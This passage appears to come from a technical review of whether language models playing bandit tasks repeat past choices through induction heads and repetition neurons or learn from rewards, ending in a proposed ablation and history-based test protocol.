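The rule works for any A and B, including pairs the model never saw in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head as one that, when a random sequence occurs a second time, attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's probability. They also propose that similar heads in larger models complete approximate matches, where the earlier text only resembles the current text.

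"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) studies 34 transformers and reports more than 50,000 ablations, each of which switches off an attention head to measure the effect. It rates the evidence that induction heads drive most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models built only from attention layers, but correlational for large models. It measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. That measure includes any use of earlier text, so it doesn't show how a model learns from payoffs.

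### The circuit on a record of choices

Suppose a language model is choosing between planets E and V, and the prompt stops where the next choice belongs:

> - Trial 1: choice=E, reward=1
> - Trial 2: choice=E, reward=0
> - Trial 3: choice=V, reward=1
> - Trial 4: choice=

Suppose the text "choice=" has occurred three times in the prompt, followed by E, E and V. An induction head would divide its attention among those three letters. If the weights are equal, E gets two-thirds of the attention, so the head favours E whatever the rewards were. This follows from the definition of an induction head, but no one appears to have traced it in a model playing a bandit task.

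If the head gives more weight to recent matches, its effect has the same form as a choice trace. Let $n$ be the number of past choices and $s$ the strength with which the head raises the letters it attends to. Suppose that each choice gets $1-\tau$ times the weight of the next one. The head then adds this amount to the score of option $k$:

$$s\,\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (1-\tau)^{j-1}\,c_{t-j}(k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (1-\tau)^{j-1}} = \frac{s}{1-(1-\tau)^n}\,C_t(k)$$

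$c_{t-j}(k)$ is 1 if the model chose option $k$ on trial $t-j$, and $C_t(k)$ is the choice trace with rate $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.3$, the head puts 54% of its attention on E and 46% on V, the latest choice. At $\tau = 0.5$, it puts 57% on V.

The head doesn't match a choice trace exactly, because its attention weights always add up to 1. With $\tau = 0.3$, the multiplier in front of the trace falls from $3.3s$ after one trial to $1.03s$ after ten. A head that attends only to past choices would have its full effect after a single choice, whereas a choice trace builds up gradually. The difference would disappear if the head put the remaining share of its attention, $(1-\tau)^n$, on tokens that name neither planet.

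The limit on total attention could also explain why the second and third copies of a failed call had much smaller effects than the first in Gumaan's experiments. Once a head puts most of its attention on one copy, another identical copy can add little.

### A copy that looks like learning

The same circuit could produce choices that seem to respond to reward. Olsson and colleagues' definition allows the match to cover several recent tokens, which could include the latest outcome. Suppose the game continues, and the record before trial 6 looks like this:

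| Trial | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | 1 |
| 2 | E | 0 |
| 3 | V | 1 |
| 4 | V | 1 |
| 5 | E | 0 |

A head that matches only "choice=" and weights all five choices equally favours E, three to two. A head that also matches the preceding loss favours V, because V followed the only earlier loss, on trial 2. An observer would see the model switch from a planet that failed to one that has given a reward every time.

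Such a head stores no values and does not compare the planets. If it matches the outcome but not the planet, it would also favour V after a loss on V, which a learner should not do. A head that matches both the outcome and the planet would reproduce whatever followed earlier losses on the same planet. If the earlier trials contain win-stay/lose-shift choices, the head would continue that pattern, but some other process must have produced the first such choices. This too is an inference from the circuit's definition, and it implies that removing induction heads could reduce apparent learning as well as repetition.

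The wording of the prompt should also matter. In the record above, the same text precedes every choice, including the next one. Many prompts instead list sentences such as "you played machine F" and end with a question, so there is no literal match and copying depends on a head that detects approximate matches. In a growing chat, the same marker precedes every answer, including the new one, so a literal match is again possible.

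### What happens when researchers remove the heads

Models with billions of parameters rely on induction heads for copying. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. They measured the probability the models assigned to the word that had followed it the first time, averaged over 5,000 shuffled lists. They removed induction heads by blocking their attention, and as a control did the same to heads chosen at random from those outside the top 300 for induction.

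The table shows that probability for the instruction-tuned versions. Removing one random head barely changes a model, so the first column is close to normal behaviour. Spreading all the probability evenly over the 500 words would give each 0.2%.

| Model | 1 random head removed | 100 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
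| Gemma2 9B | 0.50% | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.06% |

Removing induction heads cut the tendency to continue the list by a factor of about 3 in Mistral and Gemma2 and about 30 in Qwen. Llama had almost no such tendency to begin with. But one earlier occurrence of a word produces only weak copying in all four models, at most a few percent. A bandit record contains many more matches, and the model usually has only two or three valid answers.

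Bajaj and colleagues also tested copying that the prompt demonstrates. They showed Llama and Qwen lists of 14 letters, each followed by the same list again, and then a new list to reproduce. The tuned Llama gave the correct next letter with probability 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Larger removals distinguish induction heads from random ones less clearly, because removing 100 random heads was enough to lower the probability to 0.21 in Llama and to zero in Qwen.

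Removing induction heads may not always reduce repetition. Without them, the untuned Mistral and Llama became more likely to repeat the current word instead of outputting the word that had followed it earlier. Bajaj and colleagues attribute this to a different kind of copying head, so removing one copying circuit may let another have more influence on the output.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy concepts, and ablates each kind in four models. Removing the token-copying heads did not affect Llama-2-7B's accuracy at giving synonyms, but in Pythia-6.9B it also hurt performance on tasks that depend on meaning. A model playing a bandit task might copy the letter E through the token heads and the idea of "the planet chosen before" through the concept heads. The concept heads would be a better candidate for explaining the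 looser repetition in longer tasks, such as testing a protein variant similar to the last one.

### Repetition neurons and runaway text

Some of the work on copying heads began with a different problem, in which language models writing ordinary text get stuck repeating the same phrase. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) compared induction heads with individual neurons that are active during such repetition. In Gemma-2B, the largest group of induction heads was in layer 14 of 18, while the largest group of repetition neurons was in the last layer. The neurons could therefore receive signals from the heads, but their position alone does not show that they do.

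Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested repetition neurons and induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. To find repetition neurons, they compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before a loop began with its activity in the 30 tokens after. They then gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it to classify new sequences as patterned, like XHXH, or unpatterned, like ZEWF, using the arbitrary labels "Foo" and "Bar".

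Removing the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores cut the share of patterned sequences that the model recognized by 53 to 77 percentage points across five tasks. Removing 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers cut it by 38 to 68 points. Removing both cut it by more than 90 points in three of the tasks. Doan and colleagues conclude that induction heads detect a repeated structure and then activate the repetition neurons, which enforce the repetition.

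The results support a role for both the induction heads and the neurons, but do not clearly show that the heads act through the neurons. In a strict chain, removing the heads would already silence the neurons, so the extra damage from removing both suggests either that the neurons also receive other input or that enough heads survived to keep the chain working. The recognition scores may also exaggerate the effect. Without the induction heads, the model did 3 to 38 points better on unpatterned sequences. A model that gave the label "Bar" more often would also do better on these sequences and worse on patterned ones.

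Their test on generated text is closer to repeated action. In 100 texts where the model had fallen into a loop, they removed components at the point where the loop began. Removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced repetition, but removing random heads also reduced it somewhat, and removing more induction heads brought some of the repetition back. Removing repetition neurons in the last layers reduced repetition by up to 40%.

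Removing neurons in the middle layers reduced loops but hardly affected the model's ability to learn from examples. On a translation test, it lowered BLEU, a standard score out of 100, by at most 0.8 points, while removing the late neurons lowered it by 3.6 to 12 points. If repeated choices also depended on the middle-layer neurons, removing those neurons could reduce the repetition without disrupting the rest of the task.

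*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a broader theory called "induction head toxicity". In this account, loops occur when induction heads outweigh the other heads in scoring the next token. The model gives one token nearly all the probability and copies it, which lengthens the match with earlier text. The survey also reports that Mahaut and Franzon (2025) found two mechanisms behind repetition, only one of which depends on the in-context learning circuit.

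A loop of this kind and a bandit player's choices both depend on the model's own earlier output. But a loop in text grows stronger as the matching stretch gets longer, while a bandit answer is often a single letter that ends the match. Copying heads therefore explain Gumaan's failed tool calls, where the first few tokens of a copied call make the rest easy to predict, better than they explain a player that keeps answering E.

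### Heads that encode the task

A bandit record also resembles a list of worked examples, each showing what the player did next. Models can learn from examples without copying their tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate.

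To find the latter, they shuffled the answers in a set of examples so that the examples no longer showed the task, then inserted a head's average activity from the intact examples and measured how much the correct answer's probability recovered. They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap, and in the rest they overlapped by 5 to 15%. Heads that scored high on one measure still tended to score fairly high on the other.

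That correlation matters for any ablation. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on tasks learned from ten examples fell more than when they removed random heads. When they removed induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell about as much as with random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing induction heads still caused a large drop. This qualifies earlier results. For example, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) removed 1% and 3% of heads, chosen by their matching scores, and compared them with random heads.

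A model might represent its record of play as a task, such as "this player picks E" or "this player picks whatever is rewarded", though it is unknown whether models do this. Such a representation could guide the next choice without an induction head. Removing the induction heads would then leave the repetition in place, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model was not using its past choices.

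A high induction score is also weak evidence that a model depends on the head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters with and without extra snippets in which 20 random tokens occur twice. The snippets reliably strengthened induction heads but did not consistently improve learning from examples. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt performance more than removing random heads, and the relative loss was largest in models trained without the snippets. So the models with more visible copying circuits depended on them less. Similarly, finding that a head attends to past choices in a bandit task would not show that it determines the next choice.

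### Heads that work against copying

Some heads lower the probability of copying a token from the context, which is called copy suppression (McDougall and others, 2023, cited in Sabry and Belz). When Bajaj and colleagues removed randomly chosen heads with low induction scores, the models usually became more likely to continue the list. They suggest that some of those heads counteract copying in the intact model, though they did not identify which.

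Copying also seems to depend on what the text calls for. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that, in sentences that name an item again at the end, induction heads in Llama-2-7B attend selectively to the item about to be repeated. This suggests that a copying head need not give a constant bonus to everything in the record, though attention alone doesn't prove that the heads cause the repetition.

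The balance between copying and suppression could explain why some fitted repetition bonuses are positive and others negative. If suppression outweighs copying, a model would tend to switch away from its last choice, as Foster's models did when they alternated between letters. This is speculative, since those models may have alternated as a strategy.

### Do models also compute value?

If copying alone explained the model's choices, rewards would matter only as text to match. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for more than copying in Llama 3 70B. In their two-step task, the model went left or right to reach one of two states, then chose left or right again for a reward. The same choices always led to the same result. The model played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs, with random actions in the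 first seven rounds.

They scored three models of Llama's choices by how improbable each model made those choices, so lower scores are better. Q-learning, an extension of the Rescorla-Wagner model that also counts future rewards, scored 2,729, and the plain Rescorla-Wagner model scored 2,864. A model that predicted choices only from how often Llama had taken each action in the same state scored 5,745, which was worse than chance.

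This is evidence against repetition as the main process, but it doesn't measure how large the repetition effect is. A fitted repetition weight can fall to zero, so the model should fit no worse than chance unless, as seems likely, Demircan and colleagues fixed the weight, kept it above zero or scored the model on choices it was not fitted to. They also did not fit a learner that combines values with repetition, although they suggest adding one because such models tend to repeat themselves.

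They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, on each of Llama's 80 layers. One feature in layer 34 correlated with the fitted learner's prediction errors (r = 0.58). Switching it off made Llama earn less and behave less like the learner. Switching off the feature least related to prediction error did not make Llama's choices less like the learner's.

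A second task gives better evidence against pure copying. Llama read another agent's moves on a grid and had to predict its next ones. In a control version, the moves were the same but the rewards were random. Llama predicted the moves better with the correct rewards, and copying the sequence of moves cannot explain that difference. This shows that Llama can use rewards to predict another agent's choices, but the test doesn't show whether it uses them as much when making its own.

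The prediction-error signals may not be specific to value either. In a third task, Llama predicted the next item in a sequence that moved through a network of linked items, without any rewards. Its internal features again tracked prediction errors (r = 0.60), and removing one of these features lowered its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Demircan and colleagues leave open whether induction heads could produce these signals.

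Similar signals appear outside choice tasks. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of neurons that track changes in a model's chance of solving a problem. The researchers estimated that chance after each paragraph of an answer by having the model complete the answer many times from that point. A fall in the estimate marks a bad step. This supports the idea that models track expected success, though the task is reasoning rather than learning from a series of payoffs.

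### What a model keeps from the record

A model can hold useful information about a game and still choose badly. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*) had language models play repeated games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from the models' internal activity just before each choice.

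In Llama 3.1 70B, probes recovered the opponent's first and latest actions most easily and those from the middle rounds least easily. If a model stored its own choices in the same way, its first choice might keep a lasting influence. A choice trace could not capture this, because it gives older choices steadily less weight. But these probes read the opponent's actions, and how easily a probe recovers an action does not show how strongly that action affects the next choice.

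Sobotka and colleagues also used the probes to estimate the opponent's strategy and calculated the best reply to it. That reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible gain over choosing at random. A model may therefore represent which option is better without acting on it, so finding a value signal doesn't rule out perseveration.

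### The missing ablation

No published study appears to have removed copying heads from a language model during a bandit task and measured whether it repeated its choices less, so the link between induction heads and choice perseveration is unproven. The tools to test it already exist, and Gemma2 2B and 27B would be good models to use because Schmied and colleagues found strong frequency bias in 2B and little in 27B.

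A researcher would first identify induction heads on random sequences, separately from the bandit, so that the bandit results cannot influence which heads are chosen. They would then write histories in which one button has paid best and another appears most often, and record each button's probability as they remove increasing numbers of heads. They would need to measure separately how much more likely a button becomes when it appears more often in the history, and how much its probability changes when the same history shows a different payoff.

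| Effect of how often a button occurs | Effect of its payoffs | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | Stays the same | The heads copy past choices regardless of reward |
| Shrinks | Shrinks | The heads match outcomes as well, or their removal damages the model in general |
| Stays the same | Shrinks | The heads help the model use payoffs, and the repetition comes from elsewhere |
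| Stays the same | Stays the same | The choice does not depend on these heads |

The random heads used as a control should come from the same layers as the induction heads, and one version of the ablation should spare the function vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did. The researcher should also check that the model still gives valid answers. Blocking only the induction pattern, as Crosbie and Shutova did, would disrupt the model less than removing whole heads. In a bandit task, this would mean blocking attention from the answer position to the earlier choices but not to the payoffs.

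The language model could then play whole games with and without the heads. If copying causes the repetition, the fitted choice-trace weight should fall without the heads, while the learning rates fitted alongside it should change much less. Free play is harder to interpret than written histories, because a language model that repeats less also produces a different history to copy from.

The experiment requires access to a model's internals, which companies do not offer outsiders for closed models such as GPT-5.2. It is also simplest when the model answers with a single letter. If the model reasons in writing before it chooses, copying could act on what it has just written about a planet as well as on its earlier choices.

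## Which tests separate repetition from learning?

Researchers can learn a good deal from choices alone, without removing attention heads. The weakest tests reanalyse games that the model has already played. Stronger tests change the game so that payoffs and past choices favour different options. The table gives the predicted results for a pure case of each kind of chooser, with the weakest test at the top.

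| Test | Perseveration | Greedy choice | Label bias | Slow learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a choice trace to the fit | Clear positive weight | Positive weight possible | Positive weight possible | Weight near zero in a long record |
| Exchange the labels | Still repeats its early choices | Follows the payoffs | Follows the label | Follows the payoffs |
| Reverse the payoffs | Delay does not depend on the payoffs | Delay grows with the length of the first phase | Returns to the same label whatever it pays | Delay grows, then levels off |
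| Assign many plays of the worse option | Prefers the assigned option | Prefers the better option | Prefers its label | Leans only weakly towards the better option |
| Keep the choices and change the rewards | No change | Follows the new best average | No change | Small change towards the new rewards |

Most real choosers probably mix these tendencies, so a good test should measure the size of each one.

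### Adding a choice trace to an existing record

The easiest test, which Sugawara and Katahira ran on human data, is to refit existing choice data with a choice trace added to the model and check whether the gap between the learning rates shrinks.

The test is weak because a successful learner's values and choice history usually favour the same option. Suppose one arm pays 75% of the time and the other 25%, and a chooser comes to pick the better arm 80% of the time. On average, the better arm leads by 0.5 in value and 0.6 in choice trace. An 80% preference requires a lead of 1.39 in the combined score, which could come from an inverse temperature of 2.8 with no trace, a trace weight of 2.3 with an inverse temperature of 0, or half of each. Only trials where value and trace disagree can distinguish these settings, and a short game has few of them.

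This is why even a model with both asymmetric learning rates and a repetition term can fail to separate repetition from learning. *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms* simulated choices from such a model and then compared models on them. The comparison picked the true model with probability 0.47 and a simpler one, with a single learning rate and a repetition bonus, with probability 0.37. The paper therefore leaves the fuller model out of its main results.

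Xie examined how well a fit can recover the balance between reward and repetition when the researcher already knows the right formula. The simulated choosers played a bandit with four arms whose average payoffs drifted over 200 trials. Each chooser scored arm $a$ as

$$u(a) = w\,\frac{Q(a)-\bar{Q}}{c} + (1-w)\,s\,K(a)$$

$Q(a)$ is the Rescorla-Wagner value of arm $a$, $\bar{Q}$ is the average value of the four arms, and $c$ is a constant that sets the scale. $K(a)$ is 1 for the last arm chosen and 0 for the others. The sign $s$ is +1 for choosers that tend to repeat and −1 for those that tend to switch. The weight $w$ runs from 0, where only the last choice matters, to 1, where only reward matters. The chooser took the arm with the highest score on 90% of trials and picked at random on the rest.

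The fitting program used the true formula and noise level, and estimated only the learning rate, $w$ and $s$ from 150 trials. When the true $w$ was 0.1, the settings that fitted almost as well as the best one spanned an average range of 0.44 in $w$. When the true $w$ was 0.5 or more, the range was below 0.09. Fitting can therefore estimate a strong reward influence fairly well, but a weak one much less precisely.

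### Simulating known choosers

A researcher can check how reliable a particular fit is by running it on simulated choosers. These should include a pure repeater, for which the fit should return a positive trace weight and an inverse temperature near 0. Any learning rate fits a pure repeater equally well, because its learned values don't affect its choices. For this reason, Xie does not score the recovered learning rate of choosers with a $w$ of 0.

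A high correlation between true and recovered parameters is not enough to separate repetition from learning. Sugawara and Katahira recovered the parameters of their hybrid model with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98 when people saw one payoff, and between 0.75 and 0.95 when they saw both. These correlations mean that choosers with larger true values get larger estimates. They would be just as high if every estimate of the learning-rate gap were too large by 0.1, about the size of the confirmation bias still in dispute. Vidal-Perez and colleagues' comparison with simulated choosers who repeat but learn symmetrically does detect such a shift.

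That comparison is easier to make with language models than with people. A researcher can run the same model through hundreds of fresh games and fit all the data jointly, whereas a person tires after a few hundred trials. But many short games can't fully replace long ones, because the early trials of every game are ambiguous in the same way.

Eckstein and colleagues could generally identify which of their models had produced a set of simulated choices, because the less flexible models could not imitate the more flexible ones. It is harder to distinguish a learner with unequal learning rates from one with a choice trace, because the two are similarly flexible and each can imitate much of the other's behaviour.

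A regression can test for asymmetric learning without assuming a particular update rule. Sugawara and Katahira used one in their online experiment to look for the interaction between older and newer outcomes that asymmetric learning produces. They found no evidence of it, which supports the result of their model fitting.

The researcher should also check that games simulated from the fitted model reproduce the observed win-stay and lose-shift rates. Simulated games would not have reproduced those rates in Wang and colleagues' first planet study.

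Researchers need to compute the rates separately for each run or kind of chooser. In Xie's bandit with $w = 0.1$, the choosers that tended to repeat stayed on 92.5% of trials, and those that tended to switch stayed on 2.5%. The switchers earned more, so pooling the two groups made high rewards appear to lead to switching. A language model that settles on one arm in some runs and alternates in others could produce the same illusion.

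A fitted parameter at the edge of its allowed range, like the inverse temperature in Wang and colleagues' study, is another warning sign. The researcher can raise the cap in one refit and add a repetition term in another. If both fit equally well, the researcher cannot tell from the recorded choices whether the language model strictly chooses the option it values most or perseverates.

### Changing the game

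New games can break the link between value and choice history. The simplest change is to rerun every game with the labels swapped, and then with the order of the options reversed, much as Wang and colleagues did in their reversal study. This can detect a label bias but does not rule out the other three explanations.

Reversals help to separate greedy choice from slow learning. Suppose an arm gives a reward on 80% of trials for 40 trials and then on only 20%, while the other arm's estimated value stays at 0.5. If rewards match these rates exactly, a greedy chooser that averages its whole history needs another 40 trials before the old arm's average falls to 0.5. After a first phase of 200 trials, it needs another 200. A Rescorla-Wagner learner with a learning rate of 0.05 needs about 10 trials after the 40-trial phase and never more than 14, because its value cannot rise above the reward rate.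 Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by varying the length of the first phase, although both could persist equally long in a single reversal.

Perseveration and slow learning both delay the switch after a reversal, so their effects are hard to separate using reversals alone. Assigning some of the choices is a more direct test because the experimenter then controls which arm has been chosen more often.

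The abstract reproduced in the LessWrong post *linkpost choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* describes four experiments in which people made free and forced choices. The fitted learning rates showed confirmation bias only for free choices, regardless of how often the options gave rewards. This result is consistent with a real learning bias, which *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* treats as a cause of repetition. But it is also consistent with perseveration that builds up only from the chooser's own decisions, as is the gap on Claude's own trials in the casinos.

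The first free choice after a series of assigned ones is more informative than the fitted rates. If the experimenter assigns eight plays of the worse arm and four of the better one, a greedy chooser still picks the better arm, while a perseverating chooser leans towards the worse one. But if perseveration builds up only from free choices, assigned plays will not reveal it.

### The same choices with different rewards

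In the strongest test, the experimenter gives a language model two choice histories that differ only in their rewards and compares the probabilities of its next choice. Experimenters cannot rewrite a person's past rewards in this way, because people remember what happened to them.

Xie applied a related operation to models that predict someone else's choices. Researchers sometimes remove reward information from such a predictor and take a small drop in accuracy as a sign that the choosers hardly used rewards. Xie tested this inference on choosers whose use of reward was known, using the four-armed bandit described above with seven values of $w$ from 0 to 1.

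For each $w$, Xie trained predictors on 1,000 simulated choosers and tested them on 250 others. The predictors were a GRU (a recurrent neural network), a small Transformer, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which Xie fine-tuned on written records of the games. Xie then replaced the rewards in each test chooser's record with those another chooser had received on the same trials, leaving the choices and the predictors' parameters unchanged. As a reference, Xie also ran the true generator, with its true parameters, on the same altered records.

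The table shows results for $w = 1$, where only reward made the choosers more likely to repeat or switch. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities a predictor gave to the recorded choices, calculated from the published scores. Random guessing gives 0.25. The effect of the swap is the increase in average negative log-likelihood, in nats.

| Predictor | Typical probability, own rewards | Typical probability, another chooser's rewards | Cost of the swap |
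|---|---|---|---|
| True generator | 0.70 | 0.09 | 2.07 |
| GRU | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

All three networks predicted almost as well as the generator, but the swap worsened their predictions 4 to 25 times less than the generator's. Someone who had only the Transformer's result would conclude that the choosers barely used rewards, even though they used only rewards.

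The generator's loss is large because its choice rule gives its favourite arm a probability of 0.925 and every other arm 0.025, so each mismatch with the recorded choice adds a lot to the loss. A loss of 2.07 means that, with the wrong rewards, its favourite arm matched the recorded choice on only about 35% of trials, down from about 92%.

A Rescorla-Wagner model with one learning rate and one inverse temperature for all choosers predicted worse than every network, with a typical probability of 0.57. But its choice probabilities changed more like the generator's when the rewards changed. Xie measured the mismatch as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of changes. It averaged 0.41 for the simple model and between 0.50 and 0.59 for the networks. The simple model may have matched the generator better partly because it uses the same learning rule.

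The ranking changed in a second task, in which choosers searched a grid of 25 squares where neighbouring squares gave similar rewards. At full reward weight, the swap worsened predictions by 1.50 nats for the generator, 0.72 for Llama, 0.43 for the GRU and 0.02 for the Transformer. Here Llama predicted better than the simple learner and responded more faithfully. A predictor can therefore be much less sensitive to reward than the chooser, and only a test with known choosers shows by how much. Xie fine-tuned Llama only once for each setting, so Llama's exact figures are less certain than those for the smaller networks.

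How the experimenter alters the rewards also matters. In a separate set of test games, replacing every reward with 50 points worsened the generator's score by 1.04 nats, about half as much as swapping rewards between choosers. Deleting the rewards worsened the Transformer's score by 0.26 nats even at a $w$ of 0, where reward had no influence on the choosers. Deletion gives a network text unlike anything in its training, so some of the damage is unrelated to reward. Replacing rewards with other plausible rewards is safer.

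Xie's warning applies to models that predict another agent's choices. When a language model plays the bandit itself, the swap tests the chooser directly, so a small response is much better evidence that the model makes weak use of reward. The test still covers only one next choice after a fixed history. In live play, the model would have made different choices after different rewards, and the altered record may contain sequences that the model would rarely produce.

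### Why past choices predict so much

Xie also trained the networks on records without any rewards. At a $w$ of 1, the fine-tuned Llama gave the recorded choices a typical probability of 0.62, compared with 0.68 when the records included rewards. The choosers had no repetition bonus, so this accuracy came from the effect of past rewards on their choices. Each choice revealed which arm the chooser valued most at that moment, and because the payoffs drifted slowly, the arm with the highest value tended to stay highest for many trials. The networks did better than four simple rules, including one that predicts a repeat with a fixed probability, so they used more than the last choice.

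Xie's study grew out of a dispute about Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur was trained on text records of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments (*Centaur*, 2024). A slot-machine game appears as a list of key presses and points, much like the record in a language model's bandit prompt.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage over psychological models comes from regularities in people's sequences of choices. Centaur outperformed those models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the prompt left out past choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, similarly found that Centaur still beat the psychological models on two of four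 tasks when the prompt contained only the sequence of key presses, although it always did best with the full prompt.

Xie and Zhu's result held on the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not on average across 27 experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on the same data and removed parts of the prompt in those experiments. On a scale where 1 is the accuracy gained with the full prompt and 0 is chance, the models scored 0.84 without the instructions, −0.12 when placeholders such as "some points" replaced the details of stimuli and feedback, and −0.26 when only the past choices remained.

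These scores measure what the trained models depend on. Oh and Gobet did not retrain them on the shortened prompts, so a score below chance may partly reflect unfamiliar text, and past choices may contain more information than the score suggests. Neither side's evidence establishes how people chose. Even if Centaur relied entirely on past choices in a bandit task, people could still have been learning from rewards, as Xie's simulated choosers were.

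### A proposed protocol

The protocol proposed below measures repetition and learning in a language model that plays a two-armed bandit. No published study appears to have run it in this form.

1. **Write the histories.** Each contains 12 plays, eight of one machine and four of the other. In one version the frequent machine paid on six of its eight plays and the rare one on one of four. In another, the frequent machine paid on two of eight and the rare one on three of four. In the last version, no play paid anything.
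2. **Balance them.** Make each version once with machine F as the frequent one and once with J. List F first in half of the prompts, and shuffle the plays into 50 random orders. This gives 600 prompts.
3. **Record the next choice.** Read the probabilities of "F" and "J", rescale them to add up to 1, and take the log-odds of F. For a model that reasons before it answers or hides its probabilities, sample at least 50 answers per prompt.
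4. **Estimate the effects.** Fit the log-odds of F as $b_0 + b_c\,c + b_r\,r$. Here $c$ is +1 if F is the frequent machine and −1 if J is, and $r$ is +1 if F paid better and −1 if J did. Estimate $b_c$ separately for the histories without payoffs, where $r$ is 0.
5. **Calibrate the method.** Give the same histories to simulated choosers of each kind and check that the estimates identify them.
6. **Change who played.** Repeat the test with histories in which "the computer" made the plays. If the effect of frequency disappears, it depends on the model's own choices. If it remains, the text of the record is enough to produce it, as with the copying that Gumaan measured in tool calls.
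7. **Compare with free play.** Let the model play 200 games of 100 trials, fit a learner with asymmetric learning rates, a choice trace and a label bias, and use it to predict the effects measured in step 4.

The table shows the calculated estimates for four example choosers. The perseverating one has a choice trace with a rate of 0.3 and a weight of 2. The greedy one chooses at random on 10% of trials. The label-biased one has a bonus of 1 for F. The slow learner has a learning rate of 0.05, an inverse temperature of 10 and initial values of 0.

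| Chooser | Label ($b_0$) | Payoffs ($b_r$) | Frequency, with payoffs ($b_c$) | Frequency, without payoffs ($b_c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perseveration | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Greedy choice | 0 | 2.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Label bias | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow learning | 0 | 1.31 | 0.76 | 0 |

The histories without payoffs are essential because a slow learner also favours the machine it has played more. Its estimate of each machine's payoff rate starts at 0 and rises only a little with each play, so the estimate is closer to the true rate after eight plays than after four. When neither machine has paid, both estimates are still 0 and the preference disappears. If the estimates start at 0.5, the slow learner avoids the machine it has played more, because that machine's estimate has fallen further. A preference for a machine that has failed eight times over one that has failed four times is therefore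 strong evidence of repetition without reward.

A negative estimate in those histories is harder to interpret because it could come from exploration, alternation or learning that the frequent machine is bad. A language model might also behave unusually when nothing pays, so the researcher should repeat the test with small, equal payoffs for every play. Slow learning would then slightly favour the frequent machine, by an amount that shrinks with the payoffs, whereas the effect of perseveration should stay about the same.

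Step 7 shows whether the written histories and the fitted parameters agree. If the choice trace fitted to free play predicts a much larger effect of frequency than the histories show, the fit has probably attributed reward-driven repetition to perseveration. If it predicts a much smaller effect, the fitted learning rates probably account for some of the repetition that the choice trace should explain.
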